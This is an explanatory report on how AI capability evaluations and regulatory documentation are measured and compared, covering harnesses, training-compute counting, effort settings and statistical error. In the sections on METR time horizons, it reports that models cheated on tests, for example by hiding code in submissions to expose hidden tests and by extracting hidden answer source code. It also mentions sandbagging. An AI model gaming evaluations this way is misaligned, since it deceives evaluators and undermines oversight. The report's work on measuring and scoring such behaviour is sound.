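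Testers can look for sandbagging if they can read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this access since GPT-5. Ordinary users may not have it, which puts testers who work without the developer's cooperation at a disadvantage.

### One harness may not suit every model

Identical settings can favour one model over another. Suppose model C solves 70% of tasks in the harness its developer built for it but 55% in a shared harness, while model D solves 60% in both. D ranks higher on the shared test. That ranking is right for someone who will use the shared harness, but a regulator worried about what C could do when used by skilled people needs the 70% figure.

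OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's long hacking exercises when the harness preserves relevant information from earlier steps. A common harness without this feature would understate what the model can do.

Limits on tokens have a similar effect. When the UK government's AI Security Institute raised the limit in its hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and had not levelled off. FrontierMath stops each attempt at one million tokens. A limit like this is fair because it applies to every model, but the score measures ability within that limit rather than the most a model could do.

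The best reply is to use several harnesses. OpenAI suggests choosing a fixed set in advance, and Arnav would pair a standard harness with the developer's own. C's report would show both 70% and 55%, and readers could choose the figure that fits their purpose. But each additional harness makes testing more expensive, and the testers still have to choose the set. OpenAI mentions its own open-source tool, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness for coding tests. Rivals could reasonably object, since developers may train their models to work well with their own tools.

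### What outside testers need

Like the International Network, OpenAI would keep test conditions the same when comparing models but adapt them when finding out what each model can do. To judge a model's safeguards, it would have testers mount the strongest credible attack. A single common test can therefore work well for comparing models and still miss a danger.

OpenAI cites METR's time-horizon tests as a good example of a fixed set-up. The tests estimate the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a person. METR uses the same tasks and scoring for every model, with a small set of reusable harnesses. When it changed its tasks and software, it announced the change and retested models.

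Even this set-up requires judgement. METR first estimated a horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding them reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. Two testers could therefore use identical software and produce estimates that differ by a factor of two because only one had examined how the model got its answers. A common test needs a common rule for which successes to disqualify.

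Reports on common tests need common fields as well. OpenAI wants outside testers to report much of what STREAM asks of developers, and to explain how they looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and sandbagging. When a model can try repeatedly, OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. Even with a 5% success rate, an attacker would spend only $400 on average to succeed once if each attempt cost $20 and the attempts were independent.

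Testers also need assurance that the model they are given is the one the developer releases. Arnav concedes that checking this is itself a difficult problem.

A tester's funding can also affect how strict it is. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the funding for his standards body, and Kahn reports long-standing complaints that FINRA is too lenient with the brokerages that fund it. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none. One consultancy identified at least 13 that it thought qualified, though it isn't neutral either, because it advises law firms that bring claims over investments. Arnav would instead use non-profits with a mix of company, government and private funding, keep companies off their boards and prevent any one funder from becoming indispensable. His testers would also publish their results, which would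 make leniency easier to spot than if they announced only that a model had passed.

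## Can a form require comparable figures and leave methods free?

Common tests make results comparable by taking some control over measurement away from developers. Supporters of common fields want to avoid this with a form that works however a developer trains and tests its model. A form is neutral about methods if developers can fill in every field truthfully without changing how they work. Some fields meet this condition more easily than others.

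A developer can copy a release date or a licence from its records, but to report parameters, training data, compute or energy, it needs to know what to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model that was trained on 61 billion tokens of data but went over them 164 times, processing about 10 trillion tokens in all. Its developer could truthfully enter either number in a field for the amount of training data. One sentence of instructions would settle which number to use, without changing how the developer trains its model.

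### Counting one model's training compute

Training compute is the quantity with the most law attached to it, and developers can estimate it with a short formula. A model processes each token of training data in two passes. In the forward pass it predicts the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass the training software works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter for each token:

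training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations. This is below 10^25, the level above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

Suppose the developer then uses 0.7 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards its successes. It uses another 1.3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. These add 2 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Whether the model counts as a systemic risk depends on whether the rules include this extra work.

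The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Suppose another model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The EU's documentation form lists the total number of parameters, and an official who applied the formula to that number would get 3.6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

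Developers can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieve. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running for 26 days at 40% of their peak, perform about 9 × 10^24 operations. If the developer assumes 50% instead, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25. Chips sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, and the Commission excludes these repeats from the total, so a developer that takes its figure straight from the hardware may overcount.

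*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses verifying a declared figure by comparing the results of the two approaches. A large gap between the results would give an official something specific to ask about, though it wouldn't prove that the developer had lied.

### What the EU and California count

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the Commission also lists examples of computation they need not count. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has a much shorter counting rule.

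| Computation | Commission's guidelines (threshold 10^25) | SB 53 (threshold 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training other models whose parameters went into this one | Counts | Counts if the developer modifies an earlier model; merging not mentioned |
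| Training a larger model that teaches this one ("distillation") | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | Not mentioned |

The rule on synthetic data determines whether the invented model exceeds the threshold. Suppose its developer generated ten documents for each one it kept. If it counted only the documents it kept, generating them would add 0.13 × 10^24 operations, for a total of about 9.8 × 10^24. The Commission would have it count the discarded nine-tenths as well, because the developer had to generate all the documents to select the best, and this would put the model above the threshold.

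If the developer made the synthetic data publicly accessible, it would not need to count any of this work. The same model's total would then be 9.7 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This makes sense for text that a developer finds on the web, but less so for text that it generated itself.

These rules don't forbid any training method, but they aren't perfectly neutral between methods. A developer close to the threshold has a reason to distil a larger model, since the larger model's training doesn't count towards the threshold. The developer also has to keep records it might not otherwise keep, such as how much computing power it used to generate documents it later threw away. It may have generated them long before deciding which model would use them.

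Developers who follow the same counting rule can still report different figures, because the Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. If two developers each used exactly 1.0 × 10^25 operations, one could report 7.7 × 10^24 and the other 1.4 × 10^25, and both estimates would be within the margin. The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, especially before training has finished, and doesn't entitle a developer to pick the most convenient number. But a reader who sees two significant figures may assume the estimates are more precise than they are.

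The guidelines also define training compute differently for different models. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it means the cumulative total. For other general-purpose models, it means only the computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters. If developers use these definitions in the documentation form, the figure for a model just below the threshold may leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the figure for a model just above it includes that compute.

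If the invented model were ten times the size, its main run and reinforcement learning would come to 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. Generating synthetic data would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The statute doesn't specify whether generating data is part of training. The developer could argue that it isn't, because the statute mentions only the original run and later modifications. The Attorney General could reply that the statute lists what the total "shall include" without excluding everything else.

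Both thresholds may change. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an amendment, although experts and EU governments had urged it to make one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider how simple the definition is to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result, so the review would be a good time to settle the question about synthetic data.

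Counting rules, like thresholds, can go out of date. Erben and her co-authors write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before companies released reasoning models. They also warn that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, partly because newer models improve their answers by using more compute when people run them. Even if two developers counted training compute in the same way, the figures would be only a rough guide to which model is more capable.

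### A separate power over measurement

The AI Act separates requiring a figure from prescribing how to calculate it. The Act lists what developers must document, and Article 53(5), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*, lets the Commission specify "measurement and calculation methodologies" so that the documentation is comparable and verifiable. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a binding rule it makes under authority granted by an EU law. The article mentions two of the listed items in particular, those on training compute and energy consumption.

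Lawmakers apparently didn't expect a list of required facts to produce comparable figures by itself. They also put off the choice of method, so developers could begin documenting their models before anyone had agreed on how to measure them.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power. An internal document from early 2026 gave lower priority to the method for estimating energy consumption, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether this ruled out adoption during the year. The same summary lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities.

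The Commission has done some preparatory work. In April it asked AI developers to contribute to a study on energy use, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch reported in *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* that the responses should help build a measurement framework for the Act's energy objectives. In October the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was still encouraging the Commission to fulfil those objectives, according to the title of her office's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

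The guidelines on compute only partly fill the gap. They help developers work out which rules apply to a model, but they aren't binding and they let each developer choose its own method. Even so, the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that counts compute differently takes a risk.

There is no equivalent guidance for energy, although the choice of method affects the figure just as much. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips in the 26-day run draws 0.7 kilowatts. The chips alone would use about 4,400 megawatt-hours. If the other equipment and the cooling use as much again, the whole data centre would use about 8,700 megawatt-hours. A developer could defend reporting either number as the energy used in training. For now, a developer that uses the *Model Documentation Form* chooses which number to enter and describes how it calculated it.

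### Fields that presuppose an experiment

Counting rules work when the developer's records already contain the facts. But a field for human performance on a test can only contain a number if somebody has recruited suitable people and had them take the test. Virology experts, for example, are few and expensive, and a study of them could take longer than the developer has before release.

Whether a field for a study's result restricts methods depends on which answers the rule accepts. If a developer may enter "none", it can choose not to run the study. A rule that accepts only a number requires the measurement, even if it appears in a document called a reporting template. SB 53's item on third-party evaluators leaves developers free to skip outside testing, because a company that used no outside evaluators can say so.

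Developers can calculate some figures that seem to require an experiment. One example is the EU form's entry for the computation a model needs for a task of the developer's choosing. Generating text requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter for each token. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need roughly 2 × 10^16 operations to generate 100,000 tokens. But if another developer chose a task involving images, readers couldn't use the two entries to tell which model is more efficient.

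### Describing, explaining and reconciling

Authorities that want to leave methods free can have developers describe how they got each figure. This works best when a figure is a sum and the developer lists its parts. If the developer of the invented model reports 9.0, 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^24 operations for its three kinds of work, readers can include or exclude the operations used for synthetic data. They could not do this if the developer said only that it "estimated compute from hardware records". For a test score, even a full description may not be enough to allow comparison, as with developer B's two attempts per task.

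A form can also let developers either report a figure or explain why they can't. The EU form does this for training energy, where developers whose suppliers withhold information can answer "N/A". Developers then don't have to invent a number, and officials can see from the explanation where the problem is. However, this doesn't improve comparability until someone supplies the missing figure.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the ombudswoman that this exemption violates the binding text of the AI Act and makes its transparency duties unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission had told him that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. The ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and closed it in October.

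The Act calls for "known or estimated" energy consumption, which weakens the case for "N/A" because a rough estimate would be enough. When the true figure is unknown, the form suggests estimating it from the computing resources used. A company that rents 10,000 chips for 26 days knows both of those numbers and can usually find out roughly how much power such chips draw. Good reasons for leaving the field blank should therefore be rare, and an authority that accepts weak ones would make it easy for companies to avoid reporting a figure.

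Developers could also publish a figure of their own along with a reconciliation, which shows step by step how it relates to a common one. Companies do this in accounting when they report an adjusted profit beside the official one. For the invented model, whose developer counts its testing but leaves out discarded data, a reconciliation might look like this:

| Step | Operations (× 10^24) |
|---|---|
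| Main training run | 9.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.70 |
| Synthetic data the developer kept | 0.13 |
| Tests of the model | 0.05 |
| **Developer's own figure** | **9.88** |
| Remove tests of the model | −0.05 |
| Add synthetic data the developer discarded | +1.17 |
| **Figure under the Commission's rules** | **11.00** |

Readers get a figure they can compare with other companies' figures and see that discarded data accounts for nearly all of the difference. The developer can keep using its own definition, and if it thinks the common rule is misleading, it can explain why next to the numbers. This makes figures more comparable than describing a method or explaining a gap does. It also requires more, because an authority has to settle the common definition and the developer needs records detailed enough to apply it.

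Test scores are harder to reconcile. B can calculate the 50% figure from its 75% only if it logged every attempt, and it cannot calculate a score on a public hacking test from its score on a private one. To report both, B has to run the public test. Developers could then use additional methods but could not skip the common one, much as in Arnav's proposal to run a standard harness alongside the developer's own.

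### When graded forms shape the tests

A form that leaves methods free may still influence them once somebody scores the completed form. STREAM, for example, applies 20 criteria to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, but 23 if people grade written answers. Suppose a developer earns 15 of the 20 points for a multiple-choice test, or 75%. If it used a written test instead and earned the same 15 points plus one of the three additional points for its graders, it would score 16 out of 23, or 70%. Its percentage would fall even though the written test may well be better evidence of whether the model could help in a laboratory.

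Human baselines can create a similar incentive. A developer without one can earn full marks by explaining why it is missing and offering another point of comparison, while a developer that ran a small study but kept poor notes could lose points. This isn't a scoring error, since STREAM grades only the reporting, but the grade would mislead customers or journalists who treated it as a measure of how well a company tests its models.

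Graders could also push developers to run more experiments. If an index gave no credit for explaining why a result is missing, companies that cared about their ranking would have a reason to run human studies. The index would then in effect require measurements, even though no law did. This might be welcome where human studies are badly needed, but the staff who run them would have less time for tests that nobody has thought to put on a form.

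These predictions are based on how the scoring works, and they may overstate how much developers care about their grades. Graders can reduce the pressure by publishing the result for each criterion without a total and by marking explained gaps differently from unexplained ones. Anyone who wants a ranking could still add up the points, but they would have to decide for themselves how much a missing human baseline should count.

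## Can scores from different developers be compared?

With good records, a developer can convert one definition of training compute into another by adding and subtracting. Test scores can rarely be converted this way. Two developers can run the same benchmark but use different model versions, effort settings, tasks, harnesses, numbers of attempts or scoring rules. Even if all of these match, the scores will usually differ by chance. Some of these differences change a score by a fraction of a point, and others by dozens of points.

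### Model versions and effort settings

Developers often test several versions of a model before they release one. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* lists six: an early version with minimal fine-tuning, two "helpful-only" previews, two release candidates and the final model. Some versions did better on tests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score any version achieved, but the public card shows the final model's scores unless otherwise noted.

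A developer can reasonably report either the highest scores from any version of a model or the scores of the final version. The highest scores suit a company deciding whether a model might be dangerous, because it should err on the side of caution, while the final scores suit a customer who wants to know about the model on sale. But the highest scores may not describe any single version, because one version may have led in biology and another in hacking. If one developer published its highest scores and another published only those of its final model, the first would have an advantage unrelated to the models on sale.

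Some tests are too expensive to repeat for every version. Anthropic didn't rerun its human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, on the final version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Instead, it checked that the final version's scores on automated tests were close to those of the version used in the trials. This is reasonable evidence that the two versions are similar, but the trial results come from a version that Anthropic didn't release.

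A single version can also use more or less reasoning on a problem. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, software developers using the model could limit its reasoning to any number of tokens up to 128,000. A score for "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" therefore means little unless the tester also reports the limit used.

The effort setting made a large difference to the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for six effort settings. On the foundation's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at "low" effort and 62.7% at "max". But more effort didn't always help, since Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to "none",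 twice its score at "low".

A reporting format could include a field for effort, but "high" at one company need not mean the same as "high" at another. Cost in dollars is easier to compare across companies, although it depends on each company's prices and doesn't always rise with effort. For example, on the standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six, at about $26,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots a model's results at several effort levels and joins them with a line, so readers can see the range.

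### When testers leave out tasks

Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Testers usually drop tasks that won't run reliably on their computers, for example because the checks need internet access. Counting such a task as a failure would penalise the model for a fault in the tester's equipment.

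Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The model scored 63.7% on that subset, according to Paper Notes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a secondary source. Its score on the full benchmark would be about 62.3% if it failed all 11 missing tasks and about 64.5% if it solved them all. The range is 2.2 points wide because the missing tasks make up 2.2% of the benchmark.

Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, so its scores could differ from scores on the full set by at most 3.2 percentage points. It expects a much smaller effect, since models had already solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run. When it recalculated a published result for GPT-5 Mini without those tasks, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%.

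Developers can put scores from different subsets of a benchmark in the same chart. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, the Claude scores are out of 500 tasks and those for OpenAI's models are out of 477. A note at the end explains this, so readers can estimate how much it matters. Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% on the full set. Its score on OpenAI's 477 tasks would be about 71% if it solved all of the other 23 tasks, and about 76% if it solved none of them.

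If Anthropic had known which tasks OpenAI used, it could have removed this uncertainty by rescoring Claude on those tasks from its own logs, without running the model again. If developers published the result for each task, readers could compare any two models on the tasks both had tried. Developers should still choose their subset of tasks before they see the results, because otherwise they could drop tasks their model had failed and give equipment problems as the reason.

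### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

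| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's summary gives the best result on each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort settings. When the setting is the same, the gap between harnesses is about 36 points at "max", 45 at "high" and 80 at "low".

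A reader can't correct for this by adding a fixed number of points to every score from the standard harness. Effort changed Astra's score by up to 45 points on that harness but only about three on the other. Another company's model might gain far more or far less from its own developer's features, and the only way to find out is to run it.

News reports soon made an unfair comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's figure came from the standard harness and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement gives the 99.9% without naming the harness.

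OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that Sol's unexpectedly low scores roughly tripled once the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compression. If the 7.8% also tripled, Sol would score around 23%, and much of the apparent jump to 99.9% would still reflect a better model. This is a guess, because the gain may vary between sets of games.

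ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them, much like Arnav's proposal to report results from a standard harness alongside those from the developer's own. The Provider Adapter result may be closer to what a paying customer gets.

The harness also affects comparisons with people. ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, but this result comes from the Provider Adapter. In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested couldn't write programs or take notes.

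Anthropic has repeatedly changed the harness, or software around the model, that it uses for SWE-bench Verified. Before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had observed that other companies greatly improved the same model's results by refining this software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tools for running commands, editing files and planning, but Anthropic dropped the planning tool for Claude 4. For Claude Opus 4.6, it changed the prompt and reported an average of 25 trials, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a secondary source based on Anthropic's announcements and system cards.

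Independent testers change their set-ups too. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits, then retested key models, whose scores rose significantly. Its default chart now omits results from before the upgrade. The SWE-bench team, which created the benchmark, runs language models with one minimal program, mini-SWE-agent, and lists their results separately from those of more elaborate systems. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses the same program.

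| Tester and model | Known features of the set-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks; tools for commands, editing and planning |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 500 tasks; tools for commands and editing |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Changed prompt; average of 25 trials |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 477 tasks |
| Epoch AI, since February 2026 | 484 tasks; tools for commands and editing; no internet access; token limits |
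| SWE-bench, separate list for language models | mini-SWE-agent; commands only |
| Vals AI, September 2026 | mini-SWE-agent |

Small details of a harness can affect the score. Epoch AI tells models not to change the software's existing tests, because a model that renames a function and updates the tests to match may fail the official checks even if its code is good. It also deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix, so that models can't look it up. A developer could get lower scores if it left out the instruction about tests, and higher scores if it left the fix in the history.

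Disclosure sometimes lets readers judge that a change in test method hardly mattered. For TAU-bench, a test of customer-service work for airlines and shops, Anthropic raised the limit on the number of steps from 30 to 100 for Claude 4. It reported that most runs finished in under 30 steps and only one took more than 50, so the new limit probably had little effect on the score. Anthropic also disclosed that it had added text to the prompt encouraging the model to write down its thoughts, but readers can't tell how much this changed the score.

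### Several attempts, one answer

Anthropic published two SWE-bench Verified scores for each of its Claude 4 models. Opus 4 scored 72.5% in the ordinary set-up and 79.4% in a "high compute" one, while Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and 80.2%. To get the higher scores, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded any that broke the software's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose the best of the rest.

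This is a stricter use of repeated attempts than developer B's in the earlier hypothetical example. B counted a task as solved if either attempt succeeded, which requires checking both against the answer key. Anthropic submitted one answer per task and chose it without using the hidden checks. A customer could do much the same with real work, but would need a scoring model as good as Anthropic's. A field that gave only the number of attempts would not show the difference between the two methods.

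Some developers have a model answer each question many times and score its most common answer. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares three models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude scored 84.8% in a parallel mode with a 64,000-token budget, xAI's Grok 3 scored 84.6% with a majority vote over 64 tries, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 79.7% at high effort. The article states these conditions, but readers can't tell which model would lead if all three had one try and the same budget.

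Voting can raise a score a lot. If a model gives the right answer to a four-option question 40% of the time and each wrong answer 20% of the time, a vote over 64 independent tries would be right about 95% of the time. If the model instead gave one of the wrong answers most often, the vote would be wrong almost every time. The overall gain depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains, so readers can't calculate a single-try score from a voted score.

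Anthropic reported both of its Claude 4 scores, so readers can choose the one whose method is closer to a competitor's. They can't reproduce the higher score because the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts and the scoring model is private.

### Whether cheating counts

Scoring rules can change a result even when everyone agrees on what the model did. METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. All three come from the same tests, but they differ in how METR treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

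| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The same set of runs can produce three different success rates, depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose that in 100 attempts, a model solves the task honestly 40 times, cheats 20 times and fails 40 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 60% if it counts as success. If the tester leaves out the 20 attempts with cheating, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Readers can calculate all three rates if the tester publishes the three counts.

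METR's estimates are much further apart than that, partly because cheating affected some of its most informative tasks. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, it had no data on several long tasks and had to estimate Sol's performance on long work mostly from shorter work. Counting those runs as successes put the estimate far beyond the range the tests can measure reliably. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of what Sol can do.

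The rule for scoring cheating also affects how Sol ranks. Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating counts as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If one company counted runs with cheating as successes and its competitors did not, its model could appear far ahead of theirs.

Counting cheating as failure, the usual rule, suits customers who want working software, because a model that tricks the checks is no use to them. But the rule understates a model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Finding an exploit can also take skill, which matters to someone worried about hacking. The best way to score cheating depends on what the reader wants to know, and readers can choose for themselves only if testers report how often the model cheated and on which tasks.

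METR also believes harness prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A developer that warned its model against exploits might record fewer of them than one that didn't, so a common scoring rule wouldn't make their results fully comparable.

### How much could be chance

Suppose model E solves 62% of a 500-task benchmark and model F solves 65%, with one attempt per task and identical methods. The tasks are a sample of the work the models might face, and another 500 like them would give slightly different scores. Statisticians measure this variation with the standard error. For a score p on n independent tasks, it is

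standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives standard errors of about 2.2 points for E and 2.1 for F. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 3.0 points, so F's 3-point lead is about one standard error. If the models were equally capable, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point lead for E to a 9-point lead for F. With about 2,000 tasks, a 3-point lead would just reach the usual standard for statistical significance.

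This calculation treats the two scores as independent, but E and F attempted the same tasks. If readers have the result for each task, they can look only at the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. Suppose E alone solves 20 tasks and F alone solves 35. F's lead is still 15 tasks, or 3 points, but its standard error falls to about 1.5 points, so the lead is about two standard errors. If E alone solved 100 tasks and F alone solved 115, the standard error would stay at about 2.9 points. The headline scores are 62% and 65% in both cases, so readers need the result for each task to judge how strong the evidence is.

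Real leaderboards often rank models by much smaller gaps. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's top three scores on SWE-bench Verified were 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Vals ran all 500 tasks, the first and third models were four tasks apart. Their 0.8-point gap is smaller than its standard error, which is about 1.1 points if the scores are treated as independent. The comparison was fair because Vals used one harness, but the gaps are too small to show which model is better. The standard error formula also doesn't account for faulty tasks, and OpenAI found many of them in this benchmark.

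Repeating a test reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of tasks. Anthropic averaged 25 trials for Claude Opus 4.6, all on the same 500 tasks. Keenable puts that model's gain over its predecessor at about half a point. At a score of around 81%, the standard error from the choice of tasks is about 1.8 points for each model. The gain could be real on these 500 tasks and still be very weak evidence of which model is better at other programming work.

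Reporting the highest of several scores tends to inflate the result, because the highest score is partly due to chance. If a developer tested six versions of a model on 500 tasks, and each had a true score of 50% with independent errors, the highest score would average about 53%. Anthropic's practice of giving decision-makers the highest score is a reasonable precaution for judging danger, but doing the same in marketing would overstate the model's ability.

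### An audit of the public record

Readers can make these adjustments only if they can find the details. In *EVALUATION CARDS* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues checked how often those details are available. They built a public database that combines published scores with information on models and benchmarks and automatically flags what is missing. Their reporting framework draws on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run or use evaluations. Unlike STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, the database doesn't grade reports.

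The database classifies each score by up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite of several benchmarks, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and a metric. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced-mathematics part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A reader who saw only "MATH: 0.994" might compare it with a score on an easier part or a different version of the benchmark.

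The database then attaches four signals:

- **Reproducibility** shows whether the record includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test. These are the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum number of tokens. Tests of AI agents also need the harness, a plan and the limits on the run.
- **Completeness** is the share of 28 fields that the record fills in for each benchmark.
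- **Provenance** shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score, along with known risks of the benchmark.
- **Comparability** flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric that differ by more than 5%, and lists the recorded settings on which they differ.

Users can view the same record in two ways. A researcher might read that two scores differ by 0.07 and that the testers used different temperatures and numbers of worked examples. Someone who chooses the plain-language view would see a short warning instead.

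The database covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Its main findings use different denominators:

| What the researchers counted | Total | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 50,461 | 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility field |
| Pairs of model and benchmark | 49,865 | 98.2% had only one reporting party |
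| Groups in which several organisations reported the same metric | 181 | 94, or 51.9%, differed by more than 5% |

The first total is about half the number of results because several results can belong to one combination. The second is slightly smaller than the first because a model can have more than one metric on the same benchmark. The third is much smaller. The finding that half the groups disagree applies to 181 cases, equivalent to less than 0.4% of the combinations. These cases may not be typical, because organisations might be more likely to retest a model that is popular or whose original score looked suspicious.

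So few reports overlap that readers usually have nothing to check a score against. When two scores do disagree, readers may be unable to explain why, because the comparability signal can list only recorded settings, and nearly all the combinations lack at least one basic setting. For example, the database can show that two scores for a model are 10 points apart, but not whether the harness, the prompt or something else caused the gap.

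The 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. On a 30-question mathematics exam, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points, which can be enough to count as a disagreement. On a 10,000-question test, a 3-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance but wouldn't be counted. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be due to chance, and the threshold may have missed smaller gaps caused by real differences in method.

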